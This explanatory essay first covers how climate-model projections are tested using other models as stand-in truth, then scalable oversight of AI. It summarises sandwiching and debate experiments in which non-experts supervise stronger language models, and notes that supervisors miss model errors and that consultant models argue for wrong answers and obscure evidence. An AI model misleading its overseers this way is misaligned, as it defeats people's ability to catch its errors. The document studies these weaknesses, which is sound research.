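Real observations also count against the truth-centred picture. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Knutti and co-workers in which the CMIP3 average did not converge on the observations as more models were added. They also describe a check that measures the correlation between the errors of pairs of models. The correlation should be zero if the models scatter independently around the truth, but 0.5 if the truth is another draw from the same distribution as the models, because the same observations are subtracted from both models.

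An exchangeable ensemble could arise naturally. Annan and Hargreaves suggest that modellers make choices that reflect honest but uncertain beliefs about the climate. The ensemble is then centred on the modellers' average belief, which will be somewhat wrong. The truth will still look like a typical member, provided the modellers' uncertainty is about as large as their actual errors.

A model-as-truth test relies on the exchangeable picture, because one of the models serves as the truth in every rotation. If the truth-centred picture were right, the test would greatly exaggerate the error of the plain average. With 21 models, the average of the remaining 20 would typically differ from the stand-in by 1.02s, while the average of all 21 would typically differ from the real climate by only 0.22s. A weighting method could then beat the plain average in the test by correcting an error that is much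 smaller in the real projection.

### How far the Earth resembles a model

Annan and Hargreaves tested the assumption that the models and the real climate are exchangeable, using rank histograms of observed surface temperature, precipitation and sea-level pressure. The histograms departed from flat by a small but statistically significant amount. If anything, the observations fell near the middle of the ensemble too often, so the spread was slightly too wide. They concluded that counting every model equally is a reasonable starting point, and that weighting by skill could improve on it.

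This is good evidence about the present climate. Annan and Hargreaves say that they have not shown the predictions of the future to be good. A constraint method also relies on a link between past and future, so a realistic spread in the present is not enough. For the test result to apply to the real climate, the Earth's past and future, taken as a pair, must look like a draw from the models' pairs, which nobody can check yet because the Earth's future has not been observed.

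Machine-learning classifiers can usually identify whether a map of a single day's temperatures comes from a climate model or from observations, even when the map comes from a data set that was not used in training. Most models therefore share some feature that the Earth lacks. That feature may have little to do with how much the planet will warm, but it rules out the strictest version of the premise, that the models are literally indistinguishable from the Earth.

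There is also some doubt about what an ensemble's spread represents. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that Annan and Hargreaves' paper does not state this explicitly, although the later blog post describes the spread as uncertainty about how to represent the climate. Bishop and Abramowitz proposed a different ideal in 2013, an ensemble of "replicate Earths" that differ only in their natural variability. The distinction matters because models could reproduce the Earth's natural variability very well and still all simulate its response to greenhouse gases incorrectly.

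### Errors that all the models share

The four-model example shows how a method that passed the test can still fail when the models share an error. Suppose the real Earth warmed by 0.8 °C over the historical period. All four models are now in the ensemble, and σ_D is still 0.2 °C. Model B matches the observations exactly and gets 57% of the weight. Models A and C get 21% each, and D gets 1%. The weighted prediction is 2.57 °C of further warming, compared with 2.85 °C under equal weights.

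If the Earth then warms by 2.6 °C, as model B does, the weighted prediction is almost exactly right. But if it warms by 3.4 °C, the weighted prediction is 0.83 °C too low and the unweighted one only 0.55 °C too low, so the method that reduced the error by 40% in the test increases it for the real climate. Weighting worsens the stated probabilities even more. Equal weights give a 25% chance of at least 3.4 °C, because one model in four warms that much, while the weighted projection gives 1%.

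Future warming of 3.4 °C is well inside the models' range of 2.0–3.8 °C. The models' shared error is in how past warming relates to future warming. Among the four models, past warming of about 0.8 °C goes with future warming of about 2.6 °C. The real climate could differ from this pattern if, for example, all four models lacked a feedback that becomes strong only in a warmer climate.

The test scores could not have shown that anything was wrong, because the Earth's actual future warming is not used in any of the calculations. The measured gain would be 40% whether that warming was 2.6, 3.4 or 5 °C. An error shared by all the models also cancels out. If every model's future warming is too low by an amount c, correcting it changes each prediction from f_i to f_i + c and each stand-in truth from o_i to o_i + c. The prediction error is still (f_i + c) − (o_i + c) = f_i − o_i.

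Leave-one-model-out testing of the plain average cannot detect a bias shared by all the models, however large, because the prediction errors always add up to zero over a full set of rotations. In the example, the errors are +1.13, +0.33, −0.20 and −1.27 °C, which cancel apart from rounding.

The test also cannot detect an error in past warming that all the models share, because the error cancels when the method compares one model with another. Suppose the Earth will warm by 2.6 °C, like model B, but all four models simulate 0.2 °C less past warming than they should, given their future warming. The Earth's observed past warming is then 1.0 °C, so model C gets the largest weight and the prediction rises to 3.07 °C. This is 0.47 °C too high, whereas equal weights would give a prediction 0.25 °C too high.

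Real ensembles contain shared errors. *Causes of model dry and warm bias over central U.S. and impact on climate projections* compared 19 CMIP5 models with observed summers from 1979 to 2005. In the central United States, 14 models were too warm and 17 were too dry, and the multi-model average was up to 3 °C too warm and up to 43% too dry. A model from this ensemble that serves as the truth will usually be too warm and too dry, so the other models will look much more accurate than they are.

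Models can get trends wrong in the same way, which matters more for methods that use past warming. According to *Systematic climate model biases in the large-scale pattern of recent sea-surface temperature*, the eastern equatorial Pacific has cooled slightly over recent decades, and the Southern Ocean has also cooled. Models generally simulate warming in both regions, with enhanced warming in the eastern Pacific.

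This mismatch could bias a method that weights models by their global warming trend. Cooling in these regions has probably slowed global warming. If the cooling is temporary, the Earth's recent trend understates its long-term response, and the method will favour models that are not sensitive enough. If the cooling is a lasting response to greenhouse gases that the models get wrong, the lower trend may be a fair guide. A model-as-truth test can't show which explanation is right, because the oceans in the models that stand in for the real climate mostly warm in the usual model pattern.

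Scientists sometimes try to correct for errors that models share. *Over-projected Pacific warming and extreme El Niño frequency due to CMIP5 common biases* estimates the combined effect of 13 common biases on the projected Pacific climate and subtracts it. Its methods include emergent constraints, which are relationships across models between something observable today and a future change. The correction therefore relies on a similar premise, that a relationship found among models also holds for the Earth.

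### Does a good method have to pass?

Abramowitz and colleagues call success in these tests a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for skill on new data. They explain that shared biases make the models agree more with one another than with the observations, so a method can pass and still fail on the real climate, as the four-model example shows.

But the same example shows that passing is not strictly necessary. Equal weighting lost the test by a wide margin and then gave the better prediction for an Earth that warmed by 3.4 °C. Requiring a pass makes more sense as a practical rule, because if a method cannot predict the future of a simulated world, people need some special reason to expect it to work on the real one.

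For the climate around the North Atlantic, there may be such a reason. European winters depend heavily on the North Atlantic Oscillation, a see-saw in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland that steers Atlantic storms. To forecast it, scientists run a model many times from slightly different starting states and average the runs. They can then measure how well this average predicts the real winter and how well it predicts a single run of the same model. The average ought to predict the model run better, because the model is an imperfect copy of the Earth.

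In practice, models often predict the real climate better than they predict their own runs, which climate scientists call the signal-to-noise paradox. Adam Scaife and colleagues at the UK Met Office reported in 2014 that their winter forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real North Atlantic Oscillation, but a much lower one with the model's own runs. In 2020, Doug Smith and colleagues found a similar mismatch in forecasts for whole decades.

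With many runs, the correlation between the ensemble average and a single run is the square root of the predictable share of the variance. If that correlation is 0.2, only 4% of the simulated winter-to-winter variation is predictable. If the average has a correlation of 0.6 with the real winters, at least 36% of the real variation is predictable. The model then has roughly the right signal, but with too much noise or too small an amplitude.

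A method tested on such models has to find a signal that is weaker, relative to the noise, than the one in the real record, so it could fail the test and still be useful. This might partly explain why the five methods in O'Reilly and colleagues' blind test did so badly on winter precipitation in northern Europe. But nobody has shown that these methods do better on the real climate, so the failure is still a good reason for caution.

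The size of the paradox is also uncertain. Scaife and colleagues had only about 20 winters of data, so a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8.

### The dispute over the UK's 2009 projections

In 2009 the UK government published the UKCP09 climate projections, which were unusually direct in using other models as substitutes for reality. In *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections*, Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015) describe the method in detail and reject its main assumptions.

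UKCP09 was intended for people planning transport, healthcare, water supplies and coastal defences. It gave probabilities for quantities such as the temperature of the warmest summer day and the rainfall of the wettest winter day, for squares 25 km wide and overlapping 30-year periods up to 2100. Under medium emissions, its central estimate was that summer rainfall in central London would fall by 20 to 30%.

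The projections started from one climate model, HadCM3, which has hundreds of adjustable parameters. Scientists at the Met Office Hadley Centre ran the model many times with different parameter values. To save computing time, they used a simpler version for most runs, in which the ocean was a 50-metre layer without currents. The spread of the results showed how much the projections depended on the chosen values.

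Changing a model's parameters cannot reveal an error that every version of the model shares, such as a missing process. David Sexton and colleagues estimated the size of this structural error from other climate models. They treated each one as the real climate and looked for the versions of their own model that matched it best. Some mismatch always remained, in both the past and the future climate. They used these mismatches to build a "discrepancy" term, which they added to the projections for the real climate.

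In this model-as-truth test, the errors set the width of a projection. Meinshausen and colleagues later did something similar by adding their emulator's errors to an estimate based on real data.

Using other models as stand-ins for the world relies on what Frigg and colleagues call the "proxy assumption", which they argue is untenable. All current climate models share systematic errors, and comparing the models with each other can't measure those errors. They also see little reason to expect statistical processing of the output to correct these errors when the models extrapolate to a climate nobody has observed.

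They also doubt the method's assumption that each parameter has an unknown best value. In an imperfect model there may be no such value, because the setting that gives the best temperatures may give poor rainfall. They conclude that people should not trust the UKCP09 probabilities for quantitative decisions. They do not question that human activity is warming the planet, or that broad results such as faster warming over land are useful.

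The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 to this and related papers by the same critics. They argued that the general point about imperfect nonlinear models, if read broadly, would discredit much of climate science, including results the critics accept. On a narrower reading, they argued, it does not show that any particular projection is unreliable, and the critics would have to show that the errors matter for the quantity, place and period in question.

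Differences between models cannot reveal errors that the models share, so the discrepancy term in UKCP09 is better understood as a lower bound on the structural error than as an estimate of it. Including that lower bound was still an improvement on reporting only parameter uncertainty. Winsberg and Goodwin are right that how much structural error damages the projections has to be judged case by case.

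The case against precise probabilities for local rainfall is strong. In O'Reilly and colleagues' blind test, no method substantially improved projections of precipitation, even though the test used much larger regions and a much nearer period than 2100. There is much more reason for confidence in projections of large-scale temperature. In *Can we trust climate models?*, Hargreaves and Annan consider it credible that the globe will warm by about 2–4 °C over this century, depending on emissions, and that land will warm by about 50% more than the oceans. They find little evidence that predictions at fine spatial scales are trustworthy. They also defended the spread of the CMIP3 ensemble, so their doubts about fine detail do not come from a general distrust of models.

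### Adding a term for the models' common error

Statisticians have tried to build the gap between models and the world into their calculations. In *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, the Earth's future climate Y_F, given its past climate Y_H, follows a bell curve:

Y_F | Y_H ~ N( μ_F + β(Y_H − μ_H), κ²σ² )

Here μ_H and μ_F are the past and future climates of a representative model, roughly the ensemble average. The slope β describes how future climate changes with past climate across the models, and σ is the models' scatter around that line. The factor κ allows for errors that all the models share. Setting κ to 1 treats the Earth as just another model, while a larger κ widens the projection's range without moving its centre.

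Researchers must use judgement to fix the size of κ in advance. The paper explains that nobody can estimate the future discrepancy from data, because there are no observations of the future. Estimating even the past discrepancy would require an extremely long record, since it probably changes only slowly. In 2013, Rougier and colleagues suggested 1.2 for surface temperature, and the paper notes that larger values might suit processes that models simulate less well.

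Widening the range by a factor of 1.2 may give little protection, as the four-model example shows. A straight line through the four models predicts 2.56 °C of future warming for an Earth that has warmed by 0.8 °C. The models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 0.12 °C. Ignoring the uncertainty in the line itself, the 90% range is 2.56 ± 0.19 °C with κ = 1 and 2.56 ± 0.23 °C with κ = 1.2. If the real future warming were 3.4 °C, κ would have to be about 4.3 for the range to include it.

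Another weakness of the formula is that κ multiplies the models' own scatter, so the allowance for shared error is smallest when the models agree most closely, even though a shared error may be the reason they agree. Rougier and colleagues proposed adding a fixed amount as well, to keep the range from becoming too narrow, but that amount is also hard to choose. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* suggests that the spread within a family of related models could serve as a lower limit.

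Another approach, which Richard Chandler proposed in 2013, estimates the discrepancy from the gap between the models' consensus and past climate, then enlarges that estimate for the future. This does use real observations, but it relies on a single observed gap, which could be small today because of luck or tuning.

Sansom, Cummins and colleagues (2022), in *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature*, show how a passed test and a discrepancy term can work together. They represented each of 13 CMIP5 models by a simple climate model of three stacked boxes that exchange heat. When they fitted the boxes to an experiment in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, their projections for a moderate-emission scenario were badly overconfident. The errors regularly exceeded six standard deviations, although only about 5% should have exceeded two.

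They corrected this by adding a gradually changing term, learned from the full models' simulations of the past and future, to the heat supplied to the boxes. Then they ran a leave-one-out test, using only the excluded model's historical temperatures as pseudo-observations. About 95% of the errors for later temperatures were within two standard deviations.

With real observations, the method estimated less warming, with narrower ranges, than previous estimates, and gave a much lower probability of exceeding 2 °C. For their main results, the researchers set κ to 1, which treats the Earth as another model. They report that the results depend surprisingly little on κ.

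This is only partly reassuring. The term that fixed the projections corrects for differences between the boxes and the full climate models. It was learned from those models and applied unchanged to the Earth. κ only widens the uncertainty in the boxes' parameters, so if the full models share an error in how warming develops, changing κ may not reveal it. Sansom and colleagues mention the objection that such tests give only limited confidence because the models share limitations.

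### Evidence from outside the test

More direct evidence on the premise includes whether a model's errors stay the same as the climate changes. *Striking stationarity of large-scale climate model bias patterns under strong climate change* (Krinner and Flanner, 2018) compared each model's map of errors in the pre-industrial climate with all the models' error maps under four times as much carbon dioxide. In almost all cases, the most similar map came from the same model. The result was similar for two historical periods.

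The result fits Herger and colleagues' tests and supports using past errors to correct or select models when absolute values matter. Neither the result nor those tests are evidence that a method can predict how much the Earth will warm.

This evidence is only partly independent of the test, because nobody has measured an Earth with four times the carbon dioxide and future errors therefore have to be calculated against models. Krinner and Flanner acknowledge that the assumption cannot be tested directly. Their result shows that individual models keep their own peculiarities under strong warming, but an error common to all of them could still change.

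Evidence from real forecasts is less encouraging. *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* compared the biases of nine seasonal forecasting models in a training period and a test period. Most of the models had warmer biases in the test period. The shift was relatively large in four of them, because those models warmed substantially while the observations cooled. The shifts also grew with forecast length. Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem (2015), in *Assessment of bias correction under transient climate change*, likewise note that recent studies had cast doubt on the assumption that biases are constant, and that researchers had responded with corrections that change over time or with the forcing.

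These findings do not necessarily contradict Krinner and Flanner, who matched maps by correlation. Correlation measures how similar two patterns are but ignores their size, so it can stay high while a model's average error grows. Seasonal forecasts also drift away from their observed starting conditions in a way that long climate simulations do not. Still, correcting a projection by subtracting today's bias requires both the pattern and the size of the errors to stay constant.

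The most direct evidence would be a constrained forecast whose target period has passed. Myles Allen and colleagues at Oxford published one in 1999, after using temperatures up to 1996 to adjust a climate model's response. They predicted that the decade ending in 2012 would be about a quarter of a degree warmer than the decade ending in 1996, and they were right to within a few hundredths of a degree. The forecast succeeded on data that did not exist when they made it, but it concerned only global temperature less than two decades ahead. Natural variability could also have moved the outcome by more than the final error, so some of the accuracy was luck.

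Hindcasts, which predict a known part of the past from earlier data, provide a few more cases. Olson and colleagues used one to check their two methods on the Atlantic circulation, but both had almost the same error, so the check could not help them choose between them.

Judging a stated range takes many such cases. A reliable method's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, while an overconfident method's "90%" ranges might contain it only 60% of the time. A success is then 1.5 times as likely with the reliable method (0.9/0.6), and a failure is four times as likely with the overconfident one (0.4/0.1), so a failure is much more informative. A tester who started with even odds would need eight independent successes in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the method is the reliable one, which would take 80 years at one result per decade.

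Testers can get more results by scoring many regions, as Räisänen and Ruokolainen did when they compared their forecasts with observed warming over land. But neighbouring regions tend to warm together, and one slow change in the ocean can affect half a continent, so a thousand grid cells may provide only a few independent results.

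## Sandwiching: testing oversight on questions someone else can answer

In sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model that is more capable than they are, on a task that experts can do better than the model. Researchers can then score the results against the experts' answers and find the supervisors' mistakes before they cause harm.

### The design

Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) described it in detail and reported a first, simplified experiment. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well but lack some of the necessary knowledge or skill. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably use it as people want. The experts can judge the result properly. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and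 the experts.

Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model. It was trained on more medical research than any doctor could absorb, but also on many outdated findings and amateur opinions. The test was whether people without medical training could get it to give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. Clinicians would then judge whether they had succeeded.

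The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a task for which experts or an existing answer key can supply the right answers.
2. Confirm the lower gap: non-experts working alone do worse than the model.
3. Confirm the upper gap: the model working alone does worse than the experts.
4. Keep the answers, and anything the experts have written, away from the non-experts.
5. Let the non-experts use the oversight method until they are confident in the result.
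6. Score the result against the experts or the key, and score the non-experts alone and the model alone in the same way.
7. Improve the method and repeat.

Bowman and colleagues call step 5 the inner loop. The non-experts can try as many approaches as they like, but nobody tells them whether they are succeeding. The researchers find that out in the outer loop, steps 6 and 7. The goal is a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to run the outer loop on a model that outperforms every expert. Since repeated revision can overfit a method to the answers, the final score should come from a fresh task.

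### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using answer keys in place of experts. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, and both tasks used multiple-choice questions with four options. MMLU questions come largely from practice exams for students and professionals. QuALITY questions are about stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes per question, so an "expert" on this second task is just someone with more time.

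Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. The researchers dropped the best performer from each group. On MMLU, that person scored 84% unaided, while the others averaged 57%. On QuALITY, the corresponding scores were 89% and 49%. Both people had beaten the model, and the design requires participants who do worse than it. But Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that dropping them makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless.

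| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points above its best solo score on both tasks, but about 15 points below the expert estimates. On MMLU, the model had little advantage over unaided people. When asked directly, it did no better than the average participant, and four unaided people voting together scored 66.0%, about the same as the model's best score.

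The participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY, so someone who approved only those answers would still have let through many errors.

The experiment also departed from the design by showing participants the right answer after each question. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so they probably learned little from the feedback. But they could see which strategies were working, which supervisors could not do in a real case. Bowman and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and do not recommend plain chat for supervising more capable systems.

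### How much of the gain came from supervision

The participants described some sensible ways of questioning the model. They asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, and they restarted the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could check.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that MMLU participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a second data set from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 for correct answers and 5.8 for incorrect ones. If cross-examination had produced the gain, we might expect longer conversations to have helped. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer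 to the rest.

A rough calculation shows how much that strategy could raise scores. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 57%, like the average participant on MMLU. If they accept the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right 57% of the time, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%. With the model's help, participants scored 75.4%. The calculation is generous because it assumes that people can tell exactly which questions they can answer and that the model does equally well on the others. Still, it shows that people could gain this much without catching any of the model's errors.

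The strategy also becomes less useful as models improve. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same person would score 97%, only two points more than the model. If the model already answered correctly every question the person knows the answer to, the gain would be zero.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more errors, which would produce the same pattern even if the questioning helped. The reanalysis also doesn't explain the QuALITY results, where Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy. The rough calculation gives 72% for that task, but participants scored 76.8%, so they may well have been supervising the model when they checked quotations against the story.

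### Two experiments on unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics few participants knew: contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two options. The participants knew the AI was right most of the time but not always.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. For each question, they gave their own answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they wanted, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for three of each person's four. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options, a simple version of debate. Everyone received the questioning tips from the 2022 experiment.

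Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, but to finish at 71% overall, they must also have rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had argued for the right option during the conversation, so the total of 72 overstates the participants' skill.

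Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis it helped in the cases where the model was wrong, which matter most for oversight.

The second experiment gave people better conditions. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the participants read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

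| Group | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer and online research | about half of 106 | 74% | 4 points |
| AI answer, list of points and online research | about half of 106 | 73% | 6 points |
| Online research only | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

The list did not help, perhaps because specialists judged only about 40% of its points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. This difference disappeared in the second wave, which had revised instructions and a $15 bonus for most correct answers.

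People were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and verifying each one can make the conclusion look more credible.

The ten people without AI were a small group added outside the randomised experiment, but their scores varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers seems to have pulled almost everyone's score towards the AI's own 75%, which would help weak supervisors but hold back strong ones.

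These experiments tested simple methods and older models, so better methods might still work. But the results make it hard to treat the 2022 result as evidence that ordinary conversation will remain enough.

### Choosing the baseline

Whether an oversight method counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. Suppose experts answer 95 of 100 questions correctly, the model alone 80, and non-experts alone 50. Non-experts who simply consult the model get 76 right, and with a new oversight method they get 78.

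| Compared with | Baseline score | Difference | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 50 | +28 | A large success |
| Non-experts simply consulting the model | 76 | +2 | A small gain, possibly chance |
| The model alone | 80 | −2 | A failure |
| Experts | 95 | −17 | Far from solved |

All four comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows only that the model is useful to people. The natural baseline for a new method is people simply consulting the model, because they will do that anyway. Comparing against the model alone shows whether human involvement improved the answers.

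Studies of debate often use another baseline, called consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as a single model arguing for an answer and taking questions from a weaker judge. In many experiments, researchers assign the model the wrong answer half the time. This provides many cases where the model is wrong, but it makes the baseline artificially weak, because a judge who always agrees will be right only half the time. In "open consultancy", the model argues for the answer it prefers, as it would in ordinary use. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

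*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (51% before, 49% after). This is encouraging for debate, but comparing debate with a single adviser cannot show whether the judges did better than the model would have done alone.

Detecting small differences also requires many answers. To detect a true improvement from 76% to 78% four times out of five, a researcher would need about 7,000 independent answers in each group. Recchia and colleagues collected 768 in total in their first experiment.

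Average accuracy can also hide what a supervisor contributes. In the example, the model is right on 80 questions and wrong on 20. A supervisor could reach 78 by accepting 74 of the right answers and correcting 4 of the errors, or by accepting 68 and correcting 10. The second supervisor is much more useful if the model's errors are dangerous and a needless rejection only wastes some time. Someone who always accepts the model's answer would score 80 without correcting any errors. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the cases where the model was right and where it was wrong, as Recchia and colleagues did.

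Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) report a real case of conflicting baselines in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected answers from more than 420 lay people and from the model GPT-5-mini on subjects from science to spotting deception. On 122 questions where the model was least confident, showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. But the model alone scored 37.7%, so people with this help beat it by less than one question. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong.

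Xu and colleagues also tried choosing between the human's and the model's answer to each question based on how confident each was. On 952 questions, this method scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone and 49.9% for people alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's stated confidence was not a reliable way to identify them.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that combining human and AI judgments based on the AI's confidence worked better for checking facts than relying on either people or the AI. It also found that people relied too heavily on an assistant that showed its verdict and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This fits the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, in which participants saw the AI's conclusion before they began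 their research.

### Supervising software before anyone writes it

Most of these experiments use questions with one right answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to a more open task. A user who knows little about software asks for a website in a sentence or two, and the model has to write a detailed requirements document that matches what the user wants.

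Their method breaks the task into a tree of small decisions. At each branch, the user picks or ranks a few options, or replies "don't care" or "don't know". The system summarises these preferences and uses them to revise the remaining questions. After the system has covered every branch, the model writes the document.

To score the result, the researchers started from 37 real websites. For each one, a language model wrote a requirements document to represent the user's true wishes, and a language model also turned those wishes into a checklist. The score is the share of the checklist that the new document satisfies, so a document that meets 22 of 40 requirements scores 0.55.

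| Model | Coding tool alone | Plain chat | Small decisions | Gain over chat | Gain over tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 33% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 9% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 | 54% | 19% |

The paper's headline gain of 54% comes from the model for which plain chat worked worst, and the gain over the coding tool alone is only 19%. Taking a simple mean of the scores for the document's five sections also reduces the 54% to 31%. The method still beat both baselines for all three models, which is better evidence than the headline figure.

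In the main test, one language model played the user and another judged the documents, with no human users or experts involved. Human annotators considered almost all of the checklist items reasonable. The simulated user gave the same reply as the annotators in 68% of cases, close to the 72% agreement between annotators. The researchers also hired one non-expert for ten cases, and the scores again rose as the person answered more questions.

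Zhou and colleagues describe the documents as "expert-level", but they did not measure how well the model would have done under an expert's supervision. Even the best average score leaves a third of the requirements unmet.

People contribute something different here than in the 2022 experiment. Users know what they want, and a model cannot learn that from a one-sentence request, however much it knows about software. This knowledge should therefore stay useful longer than a person's knowledge of exam facts. But the test measures how well people convey what they want, not whether they would notice a serious mistake in the finished software.

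### When the model catches up with the experts

Sandwiching requires experts to outperform the model, and their lead is shrinking. Xu and colleagues had to exclude one of their nine question sets from the combination experiments because GPT-5-mini already answered 98.3% of it correctly. The same model scored 81% on difficult questions from QuALITY, while the 2022 model had scored 59% on QuALITY questions in general.

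*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) makes a more direct comparison with experts, testing them against novices using AI and models working alone. On a benchmark called MBCT, the novices scored 0.253, the experts 0.325 and the models alone 0.492. These results do not fit sandwiching, which requires experts who outperform the model. The novices' low score also shows that people with access to a better model do not always use it well. On two other benchmarks, novices with AI beat the experts.

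The best model alone had the highest score on most of the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, however, the novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211.

An answer key can still work after the model has overtaken typical experts, as long as the key is more reliable than those experts. The people who wrote it may have had more time, or may have built the question around a fact they had already established. If the key comes from ordinary expert judgement, the scores become misleading. Suppose experts answer 90% of two-option questions correctly, a supervised model answers 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. The model's measured score is how often it agrees with the experts, which is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%. Raising its true accuracy to 99% would raise that score only to 89%. A model that copied the experts,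 mistakes included, would score 100% although only 90% of its answers were correct.

Researchers can restore the gaps artificially by testing a weaker model or by giving the non-experts less time. But people have less need to supervise a weaker model, and limiting the non-experts' time does nothing about the shortage of experts.

Experts can sometimes still provide partial answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers problems that cross several specialities, where no single expert knows the right answer but each can rule out some wrong ones. Such judgements can be enough to estimate accuracy. If a question has K options, and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random, a model that is wrong will have chosen that option with probability 1/(K − 1). So if the model chooses the ruled-out option in a share q of cases, its accuracy is

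accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × q

With four options and q = 10%, the estimated accuracy is 70%. This estimate will be too high if experts mostly rule out absurd options the model would never choose.

Open-ended research is harder because there may be no list of options and no agreed answer. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), it is unclear whether the proposed oversight methods work on such tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using these methods in production.

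## Other stand-in answers for testing oversight

When no expert does better than the model, testers can still get an answer key by handicapping the overseer, letting a weaker model supervise a stronger one, planting errors, collecting partial answers from specialists, or choosing problems that a computer can check.

Most of these answer keys are right for reasons that don't depend on any model's judgement. For example, someone who writes a false step into a proof knows where it is. But some studies treat a stronger model's opinion as the right answer. Only those are model-as-truth tests in the sense used in climate science, because the climate model treated as the truth may also be wrong about the world.

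### Handicapping the judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, a baseline with a single adviser.

In early tests, researchers handicapped the judge by showing only the debaters the story that the questions were about, then scored the judge's decision against the known answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results. In 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly help the judges. In 2023, debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate also helped when language models argued.

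Consultancy did badly in these tests. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, when judges assessed human consultants, many of their errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Recchia and colleagues note that Khan's judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. This made the judges less accurate, because the consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time.

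Hiding a text from the judge can make debate look more useful than it is. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, so some of the gain came from finding evidence. A debater can give the judge the missing information by quoting the decisive sentence, but quoting doesn't supply a skill the judge lacks.

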